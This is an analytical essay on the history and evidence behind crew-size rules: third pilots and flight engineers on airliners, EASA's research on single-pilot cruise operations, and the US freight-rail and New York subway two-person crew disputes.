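Ansett acquired a sixth 767 in 1994 with the standard cockpit, and had to train its pilots for both layouts. It eventually planned to convert the other five. When it introduced the two-person Airbus A320, it offered displaced engineers jobs at Qantas, pilot training, ground jobs or paid early retirement, according to Australian Aviation's *Airline Affairs*. The American task force had not ended the argument elsewhere in the region. Bloxham's *Crewing new jets may cause strife* reported in September 1984 that Air New Zealand's pilots wanted three people in the cockpit of its 767s and the airline wanted two.

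In the United States, most of the remaining engineers' jobs lasted as long as the older jets did. *As 727s retire, so do their flight engineers*, an article in The Dallas Morning News (2002), found three engineers who were not pilots left at American, one aged 70 and two aged 75, and fewer than 100 at Delta. The FAA made pilots retire at 60 but set no such limit for engineers, so engineers could keep working, and some pilots moved to the engineer's seat when they turned 60. As airlines retired their jets with three cockpit seats in late 2001, between 250 and 350 engineers with pilot credentials had to stop work because they were too old to fly as captain or first officer.

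### The price of an accident averted

Whether a third pilot was worth the money depends on how many accidents that pilot would have prevented. The calculation below uses published figures for the cost, which Komons puts at $200,000 per aircraft a year, and for the accident rate with two-person crews, which the task force puts at 1.46 crew-related accidents per million departures. It also assumes that each aircraft makes 2,500 flights a year, about seven a day, and that a third pilot prevents 20% of crew-related accidents.

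A third pilot would then cost $200,000 ÷ 2,500, or $80, per flight and prevent 0.2 × 1.46, or 0.292, accidents per million flights. That is about $270 million per accident prevented. Putting a third pilot on all 1.7 million passenger flights that two-person crews made in 1980 would have cost about $136 million a year and prevented one accident every two years.

Changing one number at a time gives these results:

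| Change to the calculation | Cost per accident averted |
|---|---|
| None | $274 million |
| Third pilot prevents 10% of crew-related accidents | $548 million |
| Third pilot prevents 50% | $110 million |
| Third pilot prevents all of them | $55 million |
| 1,500 flights a year | $457 million |
| 3,500 flights a year | $196 million |
| 1 crew-related accident per million flights | $400 million |
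| 2 crew-related accidents per million flights | $200 million |
| Third pilot costs $100,000 a year | $137 million |
| Third pilot costs $520,000 a year, as at Ansett | $712 million |

Ansett's figure comes from the 1990s and is for a larger aircraft, so it is an upper extreme for 1981. An airline could look up its own costs and number of flights, and the accident rate was at least roughly known. The share of accidents a third pilot would prevent matters most, because nobody knew it and it could have been zero, in which case paying for one would not have improved safety.

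Accident records from the 1970s only slightly narrow the estimates of how much a third pilot improved safety. At the end of the margin of error most favorable to ALPA, the pilots' union, two-person crews had nearly 40% more crew-related accidents per departure than three-person crews. A third pilot who eliminated that excess would have prevented about 28% of the two-person crews' crew-related accidents, at a cost of about $200 million per accident prevented. The best estimate implies no benefit. These figures are not firm limits, because the two- and three-person crews flew different aircraft.

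Many of the accidents averted would also have been minor. The task force found fewer than one fatal accident per million departures throughout the decade, so a good share of crew-related accidents killed nobody. If one in three was fatal, the rule would have cost about $820 million per fatal accident averted under the original assumptions. If each of those accidents would have killed 80 people, that is about $10 million per life saved in 1980 dollars, before counting the aircraft saved and injuries prevented.

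### Evidence or economics

Komons thought the task force and ALPA's promise to accept its findings partly explained why United's pilots gave way so easily. But he believed economics was forcing the third pilot off the 737, as it had ended four-person crews in the 1960s. His judgment is more credible because his employer, the FAA, would have looked better if its evidence had settled the dispute.

The order of events supports him. Aloha, Piedmont, Frontier and Wien had all gone to two pilots before the task force existed. Its report does not seem to have persuaded United's pilots either, since Hopkins describes many of them as angry about the "giveaway" of the third seat in the year they voted to give it up.

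Evidence still limited what the two sides could bargain over. The FAA's approval of the 737 had made two-person crews legal, and by 1981 they had a long record. If their rate of crew-related accidents had been twice that of larger crews, the records would probably have shown it, and airlines would have found two-person cockpits much harder to defend. The records could not rule out a smaller difference, so the outcome could still depend on money.

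The task force mattered most to ALPA's national leaders. United's pilots insisted on three-pilot crews, Delta's insisted on two, and both groups had talked of leaving the union. Jack Bavis, a close aide to ALPA's president, J. J. O'Donnell, told Hopkins that O'Donnell never really believed the DC-9 needed a third pilot but had to defend the policy because it was in the union's constitution. Because the task force was an outside panel, O'Donnell could drop the policy without choosing between the two groups.

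Tom Ashwood, then ALPA's secretary, went further and called the panel "a set-up" between O'Donnell and Drew Lewis, the transportation secretary, with the result known in advance. Ashwood had wanted to keep fighting, and Hopkins offers no document to support the charge. O'Donnell's later appointment as Reagan's under secretary of labor makes the suspicion understandable but proves little. He could have predicted the panel's decision without arranging it, because the FAA, the manufacturers and most airlines had already committed to two pilots.

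O'Donnell accused Bill Arsenault, who had led United's pilots in the mid-1970s, of always intending to trade away the third pilot on the 737 for a better contract. He said Arsenault had first persuaded the members that safety required a third pilot, and they then refused to make the trade. The story is secondhand and comes from a rival. If it is true, the members sincerely believed a safety argument that their leader was using to bargain.

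## The dispute over flying with one pilot

Travel Tomorrow reported that between 2019 and 2022 Airbus and Dassault, which makes business jets, applied to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) for approval of long flights on which one pilot would rest while the other flew alone. When airlines removed the third crew member from the cockpit, the two remaining pilots could still check each other's work and take over from each other. With one pilot at the controls, those jobs would fall to automation, a colleague who may be asleep, or someone on the ground.

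The proposal has two versions. EASA defines extended minimum crew operations (eMCO) as flights on which one pilot may be alone at the controls during the cruise. Both pilots would still be at the controls for takeoff and landing. In single-pilot operations, only one pilot would be on board. Manufacturers have presented eMCO as a possible step toward single-pilot operations.

EASA explains that European rules currently require two pilots at the controls on every commercial jet and on any other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. One of them may leave briefly to use the toilet. A pilot may also take "controlled rest", a nap of up to 45 minutes. An eMCO segment would last two to two and a half hours.

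### The burden of proof

In 1980 Douglas had to show only that two pilots were enough to fly the DC-9-80, and the FAA would not require it to compare them with three. EASA's test for eMCO is stricter and requires the kind of comparison ALPA had wanted, because an applicant must show at least the same level of safety as today's two-pilot flights. When the evidence is inconclusive, EASA's standard keeps the larger crew, whereas the 1981 task force endorsed the smaller crew after finding no significant difference between crews of two and three.

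Accident rates cannot provide that proof in advance. Suppose two-pilot jets have one fatal accident every five million flights. Airlines would have to complete about 15 million flights with one pilot in the cruise, without a fatal accident, to show with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher. They cannot build that record until the regulator allows such flights. Manufacturers therefore have to show, for each hazard, that some system or procedure handles it as well as a second pilot would.

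A manufacturer would also have to pass the workload test for minimum crew. The European version lists the same functions as the American one. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*, point out that a separate operating rule, not this test, requires two pilots on a large aircraft. If EASA removed that rule, a manufacturer could in principle pass the test by showing that one pilot can manage everything. They explain the two-pilot rule partly by the number of people at risk, since a large airliner can carry ten to a hundred times as many passengers as a small aircraft.

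### Where the savings would come from

Airlines add one or two relief pilots on very long flights so the crew can take turns resting. Under eMCO, they could send two pilots on some flights that now need three or four, according to AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase*. That would remove from those flights the relief pilots that the 1981 task force counted on when it accepted two-person crews for long-range aircraft.

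The manufacturers' public case is about rest and staffing. Airbus has said that its new systems would let crews "better organise their presence in the cockpit during the cruise phase". AVweb describes the proposal as a response to a pilot shortage and says the second pilot could sleep properly in a rest area instead of napping in the cockpit. Pilots might well benefit, because a 45-minute nap in a seat is much less restful than two hours in a bunk.

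But most of the savings depend on regulators also letting two pilots work longer days. Otherwise, airlines would still need relief pilots on their longest flights. EASA's researchers assumed that the limits on working hours would stay as they are. Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, therefore expected airlines to pay for new systems, procedures and training and get no economic benefit. The companies that applied presumably see some commercial value in the proposal.

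It also leaves out the pressure on a pilot not to wake a resting colleague. If a flight is legal only because each pilot will get a certain amount of rest, waking a colleague early may force the aircraft to land before reaching its destination. Pilots who took part in the research raised this repeatedly, and some said the pressure would make them wait longer before asking for help.

### How EASA's study worked

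EASA commissioned the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to lead the research, with the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and the consultancy Deep Blue. The researchers reviewed earlier studies, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed European pilots and ran two simulator experiments. They then listed what a two-pilot crew does in situations such as a fire, a fuel leak or a sick passenger, and asked what would change if one pilot were asleep.

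Both sides of the dispute had access to the project. *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) lists Airbus, Dassault and Embraer in the project's consultation group, along with the airlines' international association, the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the international federation of pilots' unions. This arrangement was more open than the American certification process that ALPA complained about in 1980. But EASA was nervous about publicity. It asked the researchers to stop updating their website and decided they should not present the work at public events, although it later published their reports.

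Airbus and Dassault said their eMCO aircraft would monitor the pilot's condition and help crews with failures and briefings, but did not tell Zon and Roelen how these systems would work. The researchers mention this lack of detail several times. They could describe what such systems would need to do, but could not judge whether the manufacturers' systems would do it.

### If the only pilot awake falls ill

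When two pilots sit side by side, each can notice when something is wrong with the other. In a 1971 study that Zon and Roelen cite, pilots simulated subtle incapacitation, and their colleagues took 30 seconds to four minutes to detect it, and 90 seconds on average. A system that replaces the second pilot would have to detect incapacitation about as well.

The researchers found no single instrument that could detect when a pilot is incapacitated. Eye trackers can pick up drowsiness, but may be unreliable in poor light or when a pilot wears sunglasses. Software that checks for illogical commands has little input to analyze during a long cruise, when a healthy pilot may not touch anything for some time. The aircraft could prompt the pilot to respond at intervals, as the vigilance device in a train cab does. A flight attendant could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but might miss a subtle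 problem, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

Drowsiness is probably a much more common danger than sudden collapse. In the project's survey, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck). At that rate, it would happen in about one in 200 eMCO segments of two and a half hours. The estimate is rough because the survey did not define subtle incapacitation, and many respondents seem to have included severe fatigue. Pilots who opposed the proposal also had more reason to respond. But more than 4,000 pilots answered the questions on incapacitation or impairment, and many described falling asleep or seeing a colleague do so. This weakens the case for leaving a tired pilot alone, but it also shows that the second pilot is sometimes less attentive than the rules assume.

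Roelen and van Droogenbroeck also cite figures from the FAA's 1993 guidance on minimum crew. From 1980 to 1989, American investigators recorded 32 cases of pilot incapacitation on charter and other on-demand flights, with 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and each time the other pilot recovered the aircraft.

This is some of the best evidence for a second pilot, though it exaggerates the difference somewhat. Charter aircraft were generally smaller and less automated than airliners, and a solo pilot's illness was more likely to be recorded if it ended in a crash. The evidence is also more relevant to single-pilot operations than to eMCO, in which a second pilot is on board and the autopilot would fly the aircraft until that pilot was ready.

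Some emergencies would leave the resting pilot little time to respond. If an aircraft suddenly loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people can act usefully for only about 15 to 30 seconds. The resting pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask within that time. Zon and Roelen were unsure whether this was feasible.

### Nine crews in an A350

The larger experiment took place in September 2024 in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, recruited nine crews and excluded anyone who flew for a manufacturer. The captain left the cockpit to "rest", and the other pilot, usually a first officer, flew alone. In one scenario, a passenger fell ill over the Atlantic, seemed to improve and then had a heart attack. In the other, the aircraft lost two hydraulic systems. After returning,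 the captain was supposed to observe until the end of a 15-minute recovery period without touching anything or taking part in decisions.

Most of the solo pilots coped well with the sick passenger. Their median rating for mental demand was 3 out of 10, although one pilot rated it 8.5. The hydraulic failures were harder, and three of the nine rated their mental workload between 8 and 10. All nine switched off the correct pumps, but one accidentally disconnected the autopilot seconds after the first failure and noticed only because a second warning sounded.

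Decisions suffered more than routine actions. In 8 of the 18 simulated flights, the first officer diverted without waiting for the captain to return and recover, and in 4 of those the crew later changed the choice of airport. One solo pilot chose Lisbon without noticing that it had closed because of strong crosswinds, and realized the mistake only while explaining the decision to the captain. Cross-checking helped here even though the captain did not spot the error. But in another crew, the returning captain was the first to pick Lisbon and miss the closure, so a second pilot can also introduce mistakes.

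The captains did not fully follow the 15-minute rule in 5 of the 9 medical scenarios and 6 of the 9 hydraulic failures, and a significant number of them began helping with calculations. Several called the rule artificial. It may be unrealistic to expect the person legally responsible for the flight to watch an emergency in silence, but sleepy people are also poor judges of their own alertness.

These captains, however, had spent the time awake in a briefing room or at the coffee bar, so the experiment could show how a crew copes with separation but not how waking up affects a captain.

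### Five crews and an engine fire

A second experiment, in DLR's Airbus A320 simulator in Braunschweig, did let pilots sleep. Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of Sleep Inertia"*, wanted to measure sleep inertia, the grogginess and poor thinking that follow waking and can last up to 35 minutes. They planned for ten crews to fly twice each, once with an early awakening and once without. After ten months of recruiting they had five crews, who flew once each. They suggest several reasons for the shortfall, including that they did not pay participants and that eMCO was "politically sensitive" among aviators.

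The pilots arrived at 3 a.m. after about three and a half hours of sleep. The captain flew while the first officer slept in the cockpit seat, wearing electrodes on the face to record the sleep. For three crews, the destination airport closed after 67 minutes, the captain woke the first officer, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two crews completed the two-and-a-half-hour segment and had the same fire about 40 minutes afterward.

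The newly woken crews did the urgent steps about as fast as the crews who had had time to recover. They discharged the second fire extinguisher after an average of 2.0 minutes, compared with 1.8. They took longer to clear the fire warning, 6.1 minutes compared with 2.3, but that step was not urgent and one slow crew accounted for most of the gap. But in one of the three crews, the first officer felt unfit to help, and the captain had to do both jobs.

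Three crews are far too few to be reassuring. Even if one newly woken crew in three would make a dangerous mistake, there would be about a 30% chance that none of the three crews made one. The first officers had also woken from light sleep in the morning, and a pilot woken from deep sleep in the middle of the night would probably perform worse. Fischer and colleagues measured speed, but sleep inertia tends to affect accuracy more.

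The pilot flying alone may be the bigger problem. Four of the five captains reported high fatigue during solo flight, and several believed they had briefly nodded off. The experiment probably made this worse, because it did not allow them coffee or food. On a real eMCO flight, the solo pilot would also have to stay strapped in throughout the segment, although healthy pilots use the toilet a little less than once every two hours on average. Participants thought going more than two hours without a toilet break was nearly impossible, and possibly a bigger problem than fatigue.

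Like the pilots in United's 1969 lookout study, the participants had an interest in the outcome, and they could easily have exaggerated their ratings of fatigue and workload. The recordings of sleep, switch positions and wrong airports are less open to this objection.

Neither experiment included crews who flew the same scenario with two pilots at the controls throughout, so neither could measure how much worse one pilot was. An earlier NASA simulator study, run with the FAA and reported by Bailey and colleagues in 2017, made that comparison by giving airline pilots normal flights and system failures in different crew configurations. Pilots flying alone had a significantly higher workload and rated safety and their own performance significantly lower, but pilots overcame the failures in every configuration. A manufacturer can fairly cite this as evidence that one pilot can cope with many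 failures in today's cockpits, though a union can fairly answer that the safety margin was smaller.

### "Cannot be sufficiently demonstrated"

EASA announced the result in June 2025. Using current cockpits as its reference, it concluded that, "within the limits of the research", equivalent safety between eMCO and two-pilot flying "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". It named five concerns: detecting incapacitation, fatigue and drowsiness, sleep inertia, the loss of cross-checks, and toilet breaks.

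This does not show that flying with one pilot is unsafe. The researchers did not estimate an accident rate for eMCO, and Niedermeier and Buch warned that their sample was too small to show how likely any hazard was. The experiments also tested one pilot in an existing cockpit, without the monitoring and support systems that manufacturers say they would add. The evidence suggests that eMCO would probably be less safe in today's aircraft, but nobody outside the companies could tell whether the planned systems would make up for it. The manufacturers did not describe their designs to the researchers, so they have little ground to criticize the study for not testing them.

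They would have better grounds to object to how the study applied its standard. EASA's definition asks for an equivalent *overall* level of safety, which would let gains in one area offset losses in another. For instance, automatic emergency descents might save more lives than are lost to missed cross-checks. Zon and Roelen instead looked for situations in which one pilot would be at a disadvantage, and found several. To show that gains elsewhere offset these disadvantages, a manufacturer would need to quantify both, and neither side had produced any figures.

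The announcement was also easy to misread. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) replaces "eMCO" with "one-pilot crew operations" in the key sentence, although the experiments covered only cruise flight with a second pilot on board. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck did a preliminary review of flights with no second pilot and concluded that several significant issues needed to be resolved first.

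### Flying with no second pilot

One pilot can already legally fly many jets, at least outside commercial service. EASA has certified more than a dozen types of business jet for a single pilot, including the HondaJet and several Cessna Citations. Approval depends on certain equipment; the HondaJet, for example, must have a working autopilot. These approvals show that one person can manage a modern jet, but regulators accept a higher risk of system failure on small aircraft than on airliners.

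Regulators do not always let one pilot fly a business jet. In September 2026 the FAA withdrew exemptions that had allowed single pilots to fly some older Citations. ALPA's members fly for airlines, so the union's interest in protecting pilots' jobs does not obviously explain the decision.

Roelen and van Droogenbroeck considered several ways to replace the second pilot on an airliner. A flight attendant or other employee could train as a backup, but would have to stay in practice, and a cargo airline would have to carry an extra person. A pilot on the ground could take over the second pilot's duties for the whole flight, but the airline would still be paying for two pilots. It would save money only if one ground pilot watched several flights. That pilot could get bored and then suddenly have to deal with an emergency. The radio link to the plane would also need protection against attack.

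If no one else can take over when the only pilot collapses, automation has to fly the aircraft. Near the ground there is almost no time to respond, so the aircraft would have to be able to abandon a takeoff, choose an airport and land on its own. An airliner that can do all this could nearly fly itself. The pilot would mostly monitor it and make decisions in unforeseen situations, a difficult role for someone who may have had nothing to do for hours.

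### The unions' case

Pilots' unions have made many of the same arguments as EASA's researchers. In ALPA's *RCO Update The Fight to Keep Two Pilots on the Flight Deck* (2025), panelists said EASA's leaders had acknowledged that equivalent safety "hasn't been established", which accurately describes the finding. ALPA also warned that the pressure for smaller crews had not ended. Transport workers have campaigned under the slogan "Safety Starts With 2".

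The unions have more at stake than ALPA did in 1948, when it campaigned for a crew member who would usually not be one of its members. Any relief jobs that eMCO eliminated would be pilots' jobs, and single-pilot operations would eliminate half the jobs in the cockpit. But the most important evidence here came from the research centers, which had no cockpit jobs to protect and were hired by a regulator that had set out to write rules allowing eMCO.

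Some of the supporting evidence is less independent than it looks. ALPA hosts a July 2025 paper by aviation medicine specialists (Simons, Maher et al., 2025), which argues that sensors for detecting incapacitation are missing or unreliable and that data from flights with relief crews cannot predict how a pilot would perform alone. The first author appears to be Ries Simons, whom EASA lists as a subcontractor on its study, and both works describe the toilet problem in similar words. The paper adds medical expertise but should not count as separate confirmation.

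### Two people after Germanwings

In March 2015 a Germanwings copilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately crashed an Airbus A320 in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. EASA then advised airlines to keep at least two people in the cockpit at all times. When one pilot went to the toilet, a flight attendant could take the empty place.

This headcount rule created no jobs for pilots and few if any for cabin crew, who were already on board, so concentrated benefits do not explain it well. It also created safety risks, because each swap meant opening the cockpit door and letting in another person who might be a threat. EASA later let airlines decide whether to apply the rule based on their own risk assessments.

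In a revised bulletin, EASA judged from experience and reports from authorities and airlines that two-person policies had not introduced risks greater than that of a pilot being locked out of the cockpit. As a reason unrelated to deliberate crashes, it also cited cases in which a pilot had become incapacitated while alone and the aircraft had flown on for a long time with nobody monitoring it, "even with modern avionics".

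A flight attendant can open the door and call for help, but cannot check a fuel calculation or land the aircraft. The bulletin therefore supports having a second person, but only partly supports having a second pilot. It still poses a problem for eMCO, which would extend the time a pilot spends alone from a few minutes to more than two hours.

### Where the proposal stands

In January 2025, before the study came out, EASA moved its target for a decision from 2027 to 2030, according to *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025). The agency has since shifted its rulemaking from eMCO to "smart cockpits", which would monitor pilots' alertness and reduce their workload. Airlines would first use these systems with two pilots at the controls, and EASA will consider smaller crews only if data from those flights show that the technology improves safety.

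This order suits the unions and is also sensible. Regulators could learn how often an alertness monitor misses a drowsy pilot while a colleague is there to notice. Testing with two pilots would not show how well one copes alone, so someone would still have to run larger experiments. The drawback for manufacturers is commercial, because airlines would have to buy the new systems while still paying for the same number of pilots. Dubois, in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, expected that Airbus's Dragonfly, an advanced automation project, might remain at the research stage for years.

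Work on the technology continues under other names. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that in September 2026 EASA was preparing rules for AI across aviation while developers demonstrated systems that help pilots make decisions. Among other things, the A350 crews asked for a tool that recommends a diversion airport, which could help two pilots as well as one.

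## Train crew size rules

American freight train crews shrank over the same decades as airliner crews. The average train crew fell from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), a ruling on crew size by the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The two are a locomotive engineer, who controls the train's movement, and a conductor, who leads the crew, keeps track of the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. The current dispute is over whether the conductor has to be on the train.

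### The fireman on the diesel

On a steam locomotive, the fireman tended the fire and kept water in the boiler. Diesel locomotives don't need a fire or a boiler to run, but in 1937 the railroads agreed with the firemen's union to keep firemen on most diesels, with an exception for those under 90,000 pounds. The agreement cost the railroads little at first because diesels were still rare. By the late 1950s, diesels had almost entirely replaced steam locomotives, and the railroads were paying tens of thousands of firemen whose original duties no longer existed.

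The union argued that a fireman was a second lookout and could take over if the engineer collapsed. ALPA later made a similar argument for a third pilot. The railroads called the fireman's job featherbedding. When a national strike seemed likely in August 1963, Congress ordered binding arbitration.

That November, the arbitrators decided that most freight and yard trains could run safely without a fireman, since other crew members could keep the lookout. Railroads could eliminate up to 90% of firemen's jobs in those services, and local union officials could choose which 10% to keep. Firemen with at least ten years' service could stay until they retired or became engineers. Those with two to ten years kept their jobs unless the railroad offered them comparable ones, and those with less than two could be laid off with severance pay. Because the 90% figure is so round, it looks more like a compromise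 than a measurement of risk. The dispute continued until 1972, when the two sides agreed to turn the job into a training post for future engineers.

### Lac-Mégantic and Casselton

In July 2013 an engineer working alone parked a crude-oil train on a hill near Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, set too few hand brakes and went to a hotel for the night. A fire broke out on the locomotive, and the firefighters who put it out shut down the engine, which had been keeping the air brakes pressurized. The brakes gradually lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and derailed. The resulting explosions and fires killed 47 people and forced 2,000 to evacuate.

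A second crew member might have set more brakes or insisted on testing them properly, but would probably also have been in bed when the train began to move. Canadian investigators could not conclude that the one-person crew had contributed to the accident.

The next month, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates American railroad safety, asked an advisory committee to study crew size. During the study, an oil train hit a derailed grain train at Casselton, North Dakota, and crew members took what the FRA called "heroic actions" to contain the fire. One train had a crew of two and the other a crew of three. The committee's working group could not agree on any recommendation.

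### Three decisions on the same evidence

The FRA then changed its position twice in eight years. The Eleventh Circuit's majority and dissenting opinions quote what it said about its data each time:

| Year | Decision | The FRA on its data |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Proposed a two-person minimum, with exceptions | It had no "reliable or conclusive statistical data" on whether one-person crews were safer or less safe |
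| 2019 | Withdrew the proposal and tried to override state crew laws | Its accident data did "not establish that one-person operations are less safe" |
| 2024 | Required two people unless a railroad qualifies for an exception | It lacked "sufficient data to monetize" the benefits |

The 2016 proposal relied on the two accidents and six research reports. The reports described how engineers and conductors think through problems together, how tired they get, and how new technology adds to their mental work. According to Judge Elizabeth Branch's dissent, none of the reports had data showing that two-person crews were safer.

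In 2019 the FRA reached the opposite conclusion from the same material. It called the connection between the accidents and crew size "tangential at best". It said that the engineer at Lac-Mégantic had broken the rules, and that at Casselton one person with a well-planned emergency procedure could have responded as well. The agency also thought that one-person crews might have contributed to the industry's improving safety record.

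Another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, struck down the withdrawal in 2021. It objected that the FRA had in effect imposed a national one-person rule on the states, and that the lack of data could not justify this. The court criticized the agency for changing its position "without following its usual procedures for rulemaking", as quoted in FreightWaves' *US Circuit Court rejects FRA's actions on train crew size*.

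The Federal Railroad Administration adopted the two-person rule in *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024). The agency explained that in 2019 it had given too little weight to the concerns in the research. It also noted that some trains were now nearly three miles long, that the rate of accidents caused by human error had risen by more than 40% between 2013 and 2022, and that railroads were still learning to use a new automatic braking system.

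These trends add little to the case for requiring a second crew member. The largest (Class I) railroads all ran main-line trains with at least two people, so most of the additional human-error accidents presumably happened with two people on board. If anything, that counts slightly against relying on a second person to catch mistakes. Branch also pointed out that the FRA's figures on train length covered 2008 to 2017 and came from a study published in May 2019, the month of the withdrawal. The source for the FRA's concern about new technology was one of the six original reports, published in 2009.

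The biggest change was in the burden of proof. In 2019 the FRA asked whether anyone had shown that one-person crews were more dangerous, and in 2024 it asked whether railroads could show that such crews were at least as safe. There was too little data to show either. The three decisions also came under different presidents, Obama, Trump and Biden, who had different relations with unions and business.

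The 2024 rule combines a minimum crew size with an outcome test. Small and regional railroads may continue one-person operations that are at least two years old if they notify the FRA, adopt certain safety procedures and install alerters, which stop the train if the engineer does not respond to an alarm. They may also start new one-person operations that carry no hazardous materials. A Class I railroad must submit a risk assessment, wait through a 60-day public comment period, and convince the FRA that one person would be "as safe or safer" than two.

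### The case for keeping the conductor

The FRA received about 13,500 comments on its proposal, and more than 98.5% supported it. That figure mostly reflects how well the supporters organized, because the commenters were not a representative sample of the public. The individual accounts are more useful. A former engineer described sounding the horn and bell at a small child on the track, who didn't respond until the conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive and gave a visual warning. Another commenter said an ambulance would have waited much longer at a blocked crossing if the train had carried only one crew member.

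Blocked road crossings are probably the unions' best example of the need for a second crew member. When a long train breaks down across a road, someone may have to walk back to find the fault or separate the cars while the engineer stays at the controls. A firefighters' union added that a lone engineer might fail to give emergency crews critical information about the cargo. Accident rates would reflect little of this benefit, since they don't count delays to ambulances stuck behind a stopped train.

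An onboard conductor walking at three miles an hour would need an hour to reach the far end of a three-mile train. A conductor based in a truck might get there sooner if the roads were good, and could cover several trains. Railroads could compare how quickly each arrangement clears blocked crossings, without waiting for a crash.

The unions' argument about sudden illness is weaker for trains than for aircraft, because an airliner whose only pilot collapses still has to land, while a train can stop. The FRA nevertheless singled out an accident involving an unresponsive lone engineer as a foreseeable one that its rule could prevent, "even if the type of accident foreseen has not yet occurred". The same rule requires one-person trains to have an alerter, which brakes the train if the engineer stops responding. This already addresses much of the danger, but a sick engineer would still have no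 crewmate to give first aid.

### The case for one person

The railroads' best technical evidence is positive train control, the automatic braking system. It is designed to prevent collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed, entry into work zones and movement through switches left in the wrong position. Where it works, it takes over much of the conductor's role in catching an engineer's mistakes. But it could not have set the hand brakes at Lac-Mégantic, and the FRA listed eight safety functions of a conductor that it does not perform. The FRA also noted that the system sometimes fails or shuts down.

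Railroads also point out that freight trains in much of Europe run with one driver, which shows that one person can do the job. However, European freight trains are seldom much longer than 740 meters (less than half a mile), so their drivers have a much shorter walk when something breaks.

Finally, railroads argue that nobody has measured a safety difference. That is true, but almost nobody has been able to, because one-person operation in the United States has been limited to smaller railroads. In 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that the FRA record how many people were in the controlling cab during an accident and use the data to evaluate crew rules. The FRA's form recorded only how many were on the train. Railroads argued that the agency should have collected this information before regulating, but their argument is less convincing because they were content with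 a lack of data in 2019.

The railroads had the better argument on costs. The FRA estimated that the 2024 rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years, mainly for paperwork, alerters and government administration. It excluded conductors' wages, reasoning that railroads already used two-person crews and could apply to use one person. If a conductor costs $120,000 a year, $6.6 million would pay for only five or six over the decade. The FRA told the court that it expected two people to remain the general rule. The rule can get much safety benefit from conductors' presence only if it keeps conductors whom railroads would otherwise remove, and in that case their wages are a cost of the rule.

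Union contracts protected most of these jobs in the short term anyway. Vantuono's *FRA Crew Size Rule*, a critical commentary in the trade magazine Railway Age, acknowledges that labor agreements kept every Class I railroad from running one-person trains. Railroads could try to buy out those agreements, as Piedmont and Frontier had done with their pilots. But in 2014, conductors at BNSF, one of the largest railroads, voted down a contract that would have allowed one-person crews on some lines in exchange for higher pay and job guarantees. The contract put the future of their occupation at stake, whereas most of the airline pilots kept flying after such deals.

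### A Biden rule with a Trump defense

Six railroads and two trade associations challenged the 2024 rule. The Trump administration defended it, although Trump's first administration had withdrawn the rule's predecessor. SMART-TD, the conductors' union, joined the case on the government's side.

The court upheld the rule by two votes to one on August 11, 2026. The majority held that an agency does not need statistical proof to adopt a precautionary rule, and that the comments and research gave the FRA a reasonable basis for this one. Branch would have struck the rule down because the FRA had not adequately explained its change of position and had left out labor costs. The decision is weak evidence about safety because judges reviewing a regulation ask whether the agency's reasoning was acceptable, a standard the majority called "exceedingly deferential".

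Since 2019, political incentives have changed far more than the accident evidence. The engineers' union, BLET, gave the Trump administration "full credit" for defending the rule. In May 2026 a Republican-led House committee voted 54 to 11 to add the Railway Safety Act, which would require two-person crews, to a transportation bill. Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026) reported that Trump backed the measure while seeking union support for Republicans in the midterm elections.

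The act was still pending in late November. *Rail safety legislation within reach for Senate Democrats* (Datoc and Sivak, 2026) reported that Senator Maria Cantwell, who was preparing to lead the Commerce Committee again, called it "absolutely" a priority. In *New Railroad Safety Enhancement Act builds momentum*, SMART-TD explains its preference for a law by contrasting a federal statute with "a reversible rule or regulation". That concern is understandable after the FRA's reversals, but a statute would also be harder to change if good evidence eventually showed that one person was enough.

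### New York's subway conductors

In June 2025 the New York legislature passed a bill requiring a conductor as well as an operator on subway trains more than two cars long. The Transport Workers Union strongly supported it. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it that December (Progressive Railroading, *Hochul vetoes two-person crew mandate for NYC subway trains*, 2025).

Hochul said the bill would cost up to $10 million a year, reduce service and limit the benefits of modern trains and signals, in a statement quoted in My Hometown Today's *Hochul rejects union-backed $10M bill requiring two-person subway crews*. She wrote in her veto message that one-person operation "is safe", according to Streetsblog's *Hochul will veto controversial bill mandating two operators on most subway trains*. The Streetsblog article also reported that the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the subway,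 had used one-person trains since 2005 and was using them on the shuttles and on the A, G, M and 5 lines.

The veto removed no conductors, because the union's contract already required two people on most trains. The bill would immediately have added conductors to the trains that ran without them, and it would also have prevented the MTA from ever negotiating smaller crews on the other lines. The $10 million therefore probably understates what was at stake, just as the FRA's estimate did.

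This time the people who would bear the cost had organized allies. Reinvent Albany's *Groups Thank Governor Hochul for Vetoing Bill* (2025), a joint statement by watchdog, business and research groups, called one-person operation "the global norm" for subways. The claim came from research by New York University's Transit Costs Project, which also signed the statement. The norm is better evidence for subways than for American freight, because subway trains everywhere are fairly short and stop at stations where staff can reach them. New York can also check the claim by comparing its own one-person and two-person trains, as long as it accounts for shuttles being easier to run than long, crowded lines.

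### When accidents are too rare to decide

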